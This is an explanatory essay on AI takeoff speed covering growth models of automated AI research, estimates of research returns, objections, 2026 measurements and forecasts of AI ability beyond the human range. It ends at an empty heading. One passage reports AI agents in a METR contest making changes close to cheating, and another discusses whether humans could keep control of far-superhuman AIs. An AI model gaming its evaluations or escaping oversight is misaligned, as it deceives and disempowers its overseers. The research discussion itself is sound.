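The case for a gradual takeoff mostly assumes that people keep doing the AI research. If AI does it instead, the width of the human range matters much less. AI could take twenty years to progress visibly from the village idiot to a competent AI researcher, and then improve very quickly because it was now doing the research. On this argument, the important threshold is the ability to replace human AI researchers, whether or not the same AI can drive or write a decent novel.

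The pace could change around that level, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and its output grows tenfold a year while theirs stays flat. Total research rises by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this argument about research in general. It estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's.

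Part of that growth comes from buying more computers. Most of the debate about research feedback is about a stronger claim, that better software could keep progress accelerating without any new chips. People call this a software intelligence explosion.

### From Good's machine to a growth model

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

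Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, since a machine that was bad at poetry but better than people at designing machines would start the same process. His argument also doesn't account for the possibility that each machine will be harder to design than the last. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find, and each new machine works only 50% faster, every round takes longer than the one before.

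Under Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress. Its intelligence would supply the optimization power, which would grow as the AI improved. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and each doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be much faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, but the example shows how much depends on recalcitrance, and the ratio includes no method for measuring it.

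Economists have a model with parts that people can at least try to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of software, measured by how much research work a fixed set of computers can do when running it.
- g is the growth rate of A.
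- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- c is a constant.

L^λ does the job of optimization power here, and A^β does the job of recalcitrance.

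### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. Now suppose AI replaces all of them and the number of computers stays fixed. Doubling A doubles the research work those computers can do, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the formula, and absorbing the proportion into the constant, gives:

g = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β)

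Economists combine λ and β into a single ratio, r = λ/β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

By the same formula, g changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) when A doubles, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1, β is 1/r. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/1.2 − 1), or about 0.89, times as long as the one before if r = 1.2, and 2^(1/0.8 − 1), or about 1.19, times as long if r = 0.8.

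These look like small differences, but they add up over ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold:

| Length of the first doubling | Ten doublings at r = 0.8 | At r = 1 | At r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| One month | 24.6 months | 10 months | 6.3 months |

The starting speed matters at least as much as r. If AI made research twelve times faster on the day it replaced the researchers, a doubling that used to take a year would take a month. Software could then improve a thousandfold in about two years even with r at 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't require an r above 1. Nor is an r above 1 enough to ensure one, since with a first doubling of one year and r at 1.2, the same improvement would take more than six years.

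Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts a fast start, because soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The growth model doesn't estimate how far above the best humans a thousandfold improvement in software would take AI.

### Estimates of r

AI has not yet replaced all human researchers, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate during those years while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles once each time effort doubles, r is 1, and if it doubles twice, r is 2.

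Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. The volunteers test every proposed change and record how many Elo points it gains. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could well be above 1. But tests use computing power as well as people's time, so this may be closer to the return on experiments than the return on researchers.

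For image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement to compare with the number of people publishing papers. Its central estimates of r were above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Still, r does appear to be higher for software than for the economy as a whole, where economists have estimated it at about 0.3.

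*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) collects later estimates, including those from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The last column of the table below uses λ = 1.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Each doubling takes, compared with the last |
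|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| Forethought | several fields of software | none | 1 to 4 | 0.59 to 1 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 times |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 times |

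Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The estimates also measure different things. Those for image recognition concern the cost of training a system, while the growth model depends on the cost of running one, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can have.

Even a correct estimate of r would describe only the past. Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall. To guess when, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how efficient AI software could become compared with the human brain. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, one of them agreed that this part was especially speculative. He thought the range should have been much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

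### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would follow, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim and doesn't think its defenders have produced strong enough evidence for it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad expects an automated researcher to have the same trouble, since it would be looking for ideas in the same shrinking supply.

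The usual reply is that the growth model already includes diminishing returns, as β. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the hypothesis build them into their models. The question is then how big β is, and his own main example suggests that it can be small. He points out that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research effort had to double only about four times to produce those roughly 21 doublings, which gives an r of about 5. If the chips themselves had done the research, each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the one before.

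Another of Thorstad's reasons is that physical limits threaten to end progress in chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. People find a software explosion more plausible than one that depends on hardware because it doesn't require new chip factories. But it would run into whatever limits software has, and a high r doesn't show how far away those limits are.

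Thorstad also warns against extending a growth curve because it has held so far. A well-known model from 1960 fitted world population growth well and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation of machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Estimates of r use far more data, but they too cover only the early part of a curve that would have to continue for many more doublings.

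The number of doublings needed depends on what someone is trying to show. Thorstad disputes predictions of growth by several orders of magnitude, but he says that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Four or five quick doublings might be enough to leave governments far behind, so someone could agree with him that there won't be a singularity and still expect a fast takeoff.

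His remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Chess and Go are poor examples, because a linear rise in Elo rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning, but the other fields are better evidence for him.

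He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he asks what that could mean. The growth model measures work instead of intelligence, so it doesn't depend on the answer. When A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. But this treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of brilliant ones.

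### Experiments that need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which need scarce chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. Epoch AI warns that the simple growth model treats thinking as the only source of progress, so it overstates the case for a software explosion if experiments matter too. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

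Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research input is the square root of one multiplied by the square root of the other. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 41%, and r must exceed 2, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate.

The estimates of r would also be too high, because they are calculated as if people produced all past progress. Forethought puts annual growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs at about 4.5-fold. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, Tadepalli's data would give an r of about 0.8 rather than 1.07, far below 2.

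The equal weights are invented, and economists disagree about the real ones. Tadepalli cites estimates that range from extra researchers being useless without extra computing power to one being able to largely replace the other.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In the past, they have let researchers get the same result with much less computing power, so a fixed set of chips could run more and more experiments as software improved. If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the threshold for r in the worked example returns to 1, though the r in that example would still be below 1.

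Forethought gives a similar answer to the objection that training each new model takes months. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. But any part of the gain used to shorten training can't also be used to train a better model, so a limit on training time would still slow the feedback even if it didn't stop it.

The reply that experiments will need less compute is weaker for improvements that help only in very large models. Tadepalli reports a study by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6 over the eleven years. If those other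 gains were the only ones to continue on fixed hardware, efficiency would grow by about 9% a year and r would be roughly 0.1.

That is probably too pessimistic. Companies already train at enormous scale, so an automated researcher that found another improvement of this kind could apply it to today's chips and get a large gain at once. But the new improvement would lack the extra benefit that past ones gained as training runs grew. Discovery could also get harder, because an idea that helps only in a huge model may look worthless in a small test, and the company would have to use a large share of its chips to find out otherwise.

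### More tasks, or cheaper ones

Tadepalli's main purpose is to deal with the assumption that numbers can replace quality. In the usual growth model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore divides progress into two kinds:

- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
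- **Efficiency** is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

"Efficiency" doesn't quite have its everyday meaning here. If a model learns to write better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model could already do the task.

To sustain an explosion, AI has to both get cheaper and become able to do more tasks. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks to slow self-improvement. They are somewhat less strict in Tadepalli's formula, where extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others. Under his central assumption, AI that can do half of all research tasks can speed up research by at most a factor of six, however cheap it gets. If it can do 90%, the limit is a factor of about 370.

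If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a company is limited by its computing power instead. Suppose its computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people. It has 2,000 researchers' worth of labour whether AI can do half the tasks or nearly all of them, because learning more tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Together these imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

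Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's time horizons:

1. The length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46% of that growth comes from better software. The rest comes from more computing power, which doesn't count here.
3. Suppose AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Judging by the lengths of METR's own test tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work still left to people.
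4. The human share of research therefore shrinks quickly, and r for capability comes out at 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew values for them at random, 200,000 times, from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
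| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the growth model might be wrong. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also so close to the threshold that, under the central estimates, cutting its r by about 6% would rule out an explosion. The data on efficiency are poor, and estimates of its growth differ by a factor of about ten. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

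The high figure for capability is more doubtful than the low one for efficiency. It depends on the assumption that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it. A senior researcher might need only ten minutes to decide which experiment to run next, and the decision could still be beyond an AI that completes ten-hour programming tasks. METR's 96 tasks also weren't a sample of AI researchers' daily work.

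The growth model leaves out experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it is. But it also leaves out two things that would make one easier: AI automating all of the research, and AI having much better judgement than any human about what to study, which the model counts only as greater worker efficiency.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also separate capability from efficiency in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how strongly one part of the feedback responds to another, rather than deriving it from a model of individual tasks. This requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of the historical record. If companies measured these responses as automation progressed, they could find out whether the feedback was sustaining itself, and they wouldn't first need to know how long every research task takes.

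### How much research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it published only the totals. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads".

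Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and for free, leaving people the other 74%. If progress needs every task in fixed proportions, it could then be at most about 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's central assumption raises that limit to about 2.2. The real effect should be well below either figure, because Claude is neither instant nor free and people have to supervise it. If AI did 50% of the work, the limits would be 2 and about 6, so a large acceleration could still follow if the share keeps rising as it did between February and August.

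Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are higher. In a July 2026 note, METR cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold at Anthropic and around twofold in its own survey, and says both reports urge a great deal of caution. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code its staff merged, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic asked 18 people whether its Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software, and 4 said yes.

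METR's note tries to compare people and AI agents at AI research by what their improvements cost. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR compared how much improvement a given budget buys from people and from AI agents working alone. It calls the budget at which the two are equal the "expenditure horizon". AI agents produce more improvement than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

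METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the hours behind each improvement. For comparison, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record, then reran their solutions to remove lucky results.

| Model | Gain in speed after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
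|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The best agents therefore achieved about as much as one or two ordinary human contributions, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of that gain. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data. Some of the rejected changes came close to cheating, such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the required standard.

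METR explains the plateau by comparing agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They strip those quickly, and sending in more pickers doesn't help. This is a limit on capability in Tadepalli's sense, whereas he calculated that efficiency was the likelier obstacle. The two results are compatible, because METR measured how much agents could do in mid-2026 and Tadepalli estimated how fast that was changing. GPT-5 found nothing and GPT-5.5 found something, so the capability limit does seem to be rising.

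The dollar figures are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, since it didn't count the research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere. The agents also wasted money, spending 70% to 90% of it on experiments, and the record they started from already included some work by AI. The study didn't cover people and AI working together, which is how most companies use AI. Both developers have since released stronger models.

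The contest offers some support to people who doubt that computing power will hold research back. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The resources needed for a 1% gain also stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which would mean a β near zero and an enormous r. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. NanoGPT's experiments are also unusually quick. Each training run takes a couple of minutes, while a company testing an idea on its largest models may have to wait weeks.

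A timed contest also removes much of what makes research difficult, because everyone already knows what counts as success. METR acknowledges that many parts of AI research can't easily be treated as improving an existing score, and would ideally test agents on several different hard problems. Even in this contest, the agents' work was less original than people's. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of which only rearranged a few settings. Human contributors more often change the model's architecture or the surrounding system, and those changes are more likely to be useful for other models.

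## Forecasts that measure AI in units of human ability

A growth model can predict that AI software will become a million times more efficient, but not how much smarter the AI will be. Forecasters who expect very fast progress have to estimate that too, and they usually do so by comparing AI with the differences between people. They describe how far AI will go using the gap between an average professional and the best one, even though they expect AI to exceed the human range.

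### What a tenfold increase buys

Greenblatt gave the most explicit estimate, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware.

His median guess is that effective compute would rise about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over AI research completely, if the company went as fast as it could. That is six tenfold steps. Leaving aside whether research feedback can deliver so much, he asks what the six steps would buy. His answer is that each could buy three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, all at once. (In a normal distribution, about 84% of people fall below one standard deviation above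 the average, and about 98% fall below two.)

| | When AI takes over the research | After six tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | about 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in most research fields | 1 standard deviation below the best human | about 6 above |

The figures are rounded, and multiplying them exactly gives closer to 15 million copies. The starting speed of 50 includes a factor of three for never resting and a factor of two for better coordination, so the AI doesn't think 50 times as fast.

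To show what it means to be six standard deviations above the best human, Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members. Its best member is about five standard deviations above the median.

| Standard deviations above the median | Position in the profession | Improvement in rank from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,000th | 3-fold |
| 2 | 45,500th | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17-fold |
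| 4 | 63rd | 43-fold |
| 5 | best of about 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| 6 | best of about 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| 7 | best of about 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |

The AI would be at about 11 standard deviations. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out somewhere between seven and nine. Beyond that, the unit stands for more of whatever makes some people better than others, in amounts that no person could have. He therefore doesn't take the normal curve literally, which would imply that you'd have to search more than 10^21 Earths to find a person as good as the AI.

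### Four sources for one number

The 1.2 figure comes from comparisons that give very different rates. The last column of the table below applies each rate to all six steps, starting one standard deviation below the best human.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold step | Final position above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | 5 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on Codeforces | about 1 | 5 |
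| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 | 11 to 23 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 11 to 35 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the US law school admission test, 1.9 on a calculus exam and 0.5 on the SAT, the college admission test. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. On Codeforces, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase in compute from o1-preview to o1.

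In the brain calculation, one standard deviation of brain size is about 12% of volume and goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. Making something ten times as big takes about 20 increases of 12%, so a tenfold increase corresponds to 20 times 0.3, or 6, standard deviations of IQ. But when developers have ten times the compute, they normally use part of it for more data and make the model only about three times as big, which halves the figure to 3. The correlation may also overstate the effect of brain size, since harmful mutations could make a brain both smaller and worse. And the calculation extends this weak correlation to a tenfold increase, although the largest brain in Alexander's sample of 46 men was only about 1.4 times the size of the smallest.

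Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with a bit less than three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt warns that comparing moments within a single run can exaggerate the rate, and that Go programs historically moved through the human range more slowly. The rate might be nearer 1 without the search that AlphaGo Zero does before each move.

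He puts most weight on the language models, and the brain figure pulls his estimate up a little. He describes the result as a bit above 1 "with huge error bars". He also admits that his standard deviations come from the scores of everyone who takes a test, but he applies them to people within a profession, who are presumably more alike.

### Ranks and standard deviations

Greenblatt also considers a simpler conversion, in which each tenfold step improves the AI's rank among professionals twentyfold. One step would take an AI from the level of the 1,000th-best software engineer to that of the 50th-best. Once the AI is the best on Earth, a further tenfold improvement in rank would make it as good as the best engineer among the populations of ten Earths.

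Six steps, each a factor of 20, multiply to 64 million. An AI that starts at 100th place in a typical research field and moves up by that factor would be roughly as good as the field's best researcher across a million Earths. In a profession of two million people, that is only about 7.1 standard deviations above the median, or two above the best human. Under the other conversion, the same AI is six standard deviations above the best human.

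The last column of the table of ranks shows why. Gaining one standard deviation improves a person's rank about threefold near the median, but a hundredfold or more near the top. For a good professional, going from 1.5 to 2.7 standard deviations is a 19-fold improvement in rank, so the two conversions agree. For the best person in the field, the same gain of 1.2 standard deviations is about a thousandfold improvement. An AI whose rank improves by the same factor each year therefore gains fewer standard deviations each year.

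Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall. He thinks ranks may fit better around the level of the very best humans, where standard deviations predict faster progress than AI has historically made. Beyond that level, he thinks ranks predict progress that is too slow. His example is Go, where he guesses that the best program anyone could build now has between a thousand and a hundred million times the effective compute of the first program to beat the best human. With a thousand times the compute, ranks would predict a program as good as the best player from about 8,000 Earths. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

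The choice of conversion matters because Greenblatt also uses this scale to judge whether people could keep control of such systems. He thinks AIs four standard deviations above the human range might just barely be controllable, with strict limits on their speed and numbers and a lot of human auditing. He thinks AIs as strong, fast and numerous as those in his main estimate probably wouldn't be. The same six steps put the AI's ability below the four-standard-deviation mark under one conversion and well above it under the other.

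He also has broader doubts. AI's abilities are uneven, so no single position on a human scale would describe it. Being six standard deviations better might make little difference in some fields. The best AI researchers seem to get much more done than ordinary ones, which suggests that returns to ability haven't flattened by the top of the human range, but he says they could still fall sharply just beyond it.

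### Milestones one gap apart

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, measures AI in a bigger unit, the gap between the median and best researchers at a leading AI company.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | How much the AI speeds up software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the best coder's job, faster and cheaply | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 times |
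| Superhuman AI researcher | the best AI researcher's job, faster and cheaply | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, two more gaps above the best researcher | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task, two gaps above the best professional | | 2,000 times |

The times are medians for the case where nobody adds computing power for training. With the speed-ups included, the median for the whole sequence is about one year.

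To estimate the gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Two more gaps of 3.25 multiply to about 10, which is why the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. Because the gap is applied twice, small disagreements about its size have a large effect on the result. Two gaps of 6.25 would multiply to 39 instead of 10. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a guess that the best employees use computing power ten times as well as the median, and two gaps of that size would make the AI a hundred times better than the best person.

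The forecast also needs to know how long the extra gaps take to cross. It assumes that every doubling of all the research ever done improves AI by the same factor, so a gap above the best human takes as many doublings as the same gap below. The sums go like this:

1. Suppose people have done ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher, and need five more years to match the best. Total research has then grown 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15.
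2. Two more gaps require it to grow 1.5-fold twice, from 15 to about 34. That takes another 19 years.
3. If the first gap had taken ten years instead of five, the next two would take 60.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the uncertainty, giving an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for this stage. But nobody has seen an AI cross a gap like this above the level of the best researcher, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that it behaves like the gap below that level.

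Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by arguing that researchers' taste shows no sign of levelling off at the top, and they guess that there's room for at least a thousandfold improvement. They also suggest that with a thousand Earths, or a million, there would be somebody about ten times as good as today's best. That is hard to reconcile with their own assumption that skill is lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. If the best of a company's 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the taste of the median, the best person among a million copies of that company would be only about three times as good as the original best. A distribution with more extreme people would give a higher figure. They call this part of their argument highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

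Greenblatt also tried a version of this method. If AI took two years to go from the median employee to the best few, and then made five years of normal progress in one, it would cross 2.5 more gaps of that size. He counts each gap as three standard deviations, which gives 7.5, close to the 7.2 from his main method. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the two years are only an illustration. If AI instead crossed the first gap in one year while research was already running at three times its normal speed, that year would count as three years of normal progress, and the total would fall to five standard deviations.

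### The later model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this forecast. It keeps two further gaps but defines them in standard deviations. To measure an AI this way, you imagine drawing unlimited researchers from parallel Earths, find the AI's percentile among them, and convert it to standard deviations using a normal curve. A superintelligent AI researcher has to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median.

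In a company of 1,000, the best researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the milestone, at three times that distance, is 9.3 above it. Greenblatt guesses that human variation runs out by that point. If so, no number of Earths would contain a person that good, the AI would be better than 100% of people, and the conversion would return infinity. The definition therefore works only if the normal curve is extended beyond the range of human ability.

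The result also depends on whose median you start from. In AI research, Greenblatt's AI would end up nearly 12 standard deviations above the median of its profession. On the same scale, he puts the median employee of an AI company at 1.5 and the best few at 4.5. The two extra gaps end at 10.5 if measured from that median employee, so the AI would cross them, but they end at 15 if measured from the median of the whole profession, so it would fall short.

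The new model gives a slower median takeoff than the old one. The main cause appears to be the new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, which the forecasters now base on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the 2025 forecast each took about 30% less time. Progress still accelerates in 38% of the new simulations. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gives a 60% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years.

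Forecasters now use AI's progress within the human range to help predict its progress beyond that range. This is better than guessing, but it would be misleading if AI improves at a different rate once there are no human experts to learn from.

### How METR's time horizon works

The AI Futures model gets its date for automated coding from METR's time horizon, which uses human working time as its unit. METR constructs it in four steps:

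1. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

One way to write the curve is:

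chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With k at 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI spends working, which may be a few minutes.

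| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate METR's correction. In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon at a little over four months.

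METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose, for example, that the tasks take either one hour or 16 hours, and a model solves 80% of the short ones and 12 of the 20 long ones (60%). Its success rate is above 50% even on the long tasks, so the curve has to be extended past them, and it crosses 50% at about 50 hours. Solving one fewer long task would lower the horizon to 26 hours, and solving one more would raise it to 150.

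In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo points out a flaw that the same example illustrates. If the model improves from 80% to 95% on the short tasks and stays the same on the long ones, the curve gets steeper and the horizon drops from 50 hours to 25, even though the model is strictly better. He doubts that this matters much in practice. He also understands that the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so an hour at one end of the scale may not equal an hour at the other.

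Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to build them and pay experts to do them, which costs more as the tasks get longer. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when people would most want to know whether the trend was speeding up.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around 20 times longer for software work that is easy to check than for METR's tasks. Its author had previously expected a factor of about four. Twenty times 16 hours is eight working weeks. Nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

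Forecasts that rely on the measure can still change quickly. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It describes that milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

### Measuring without people

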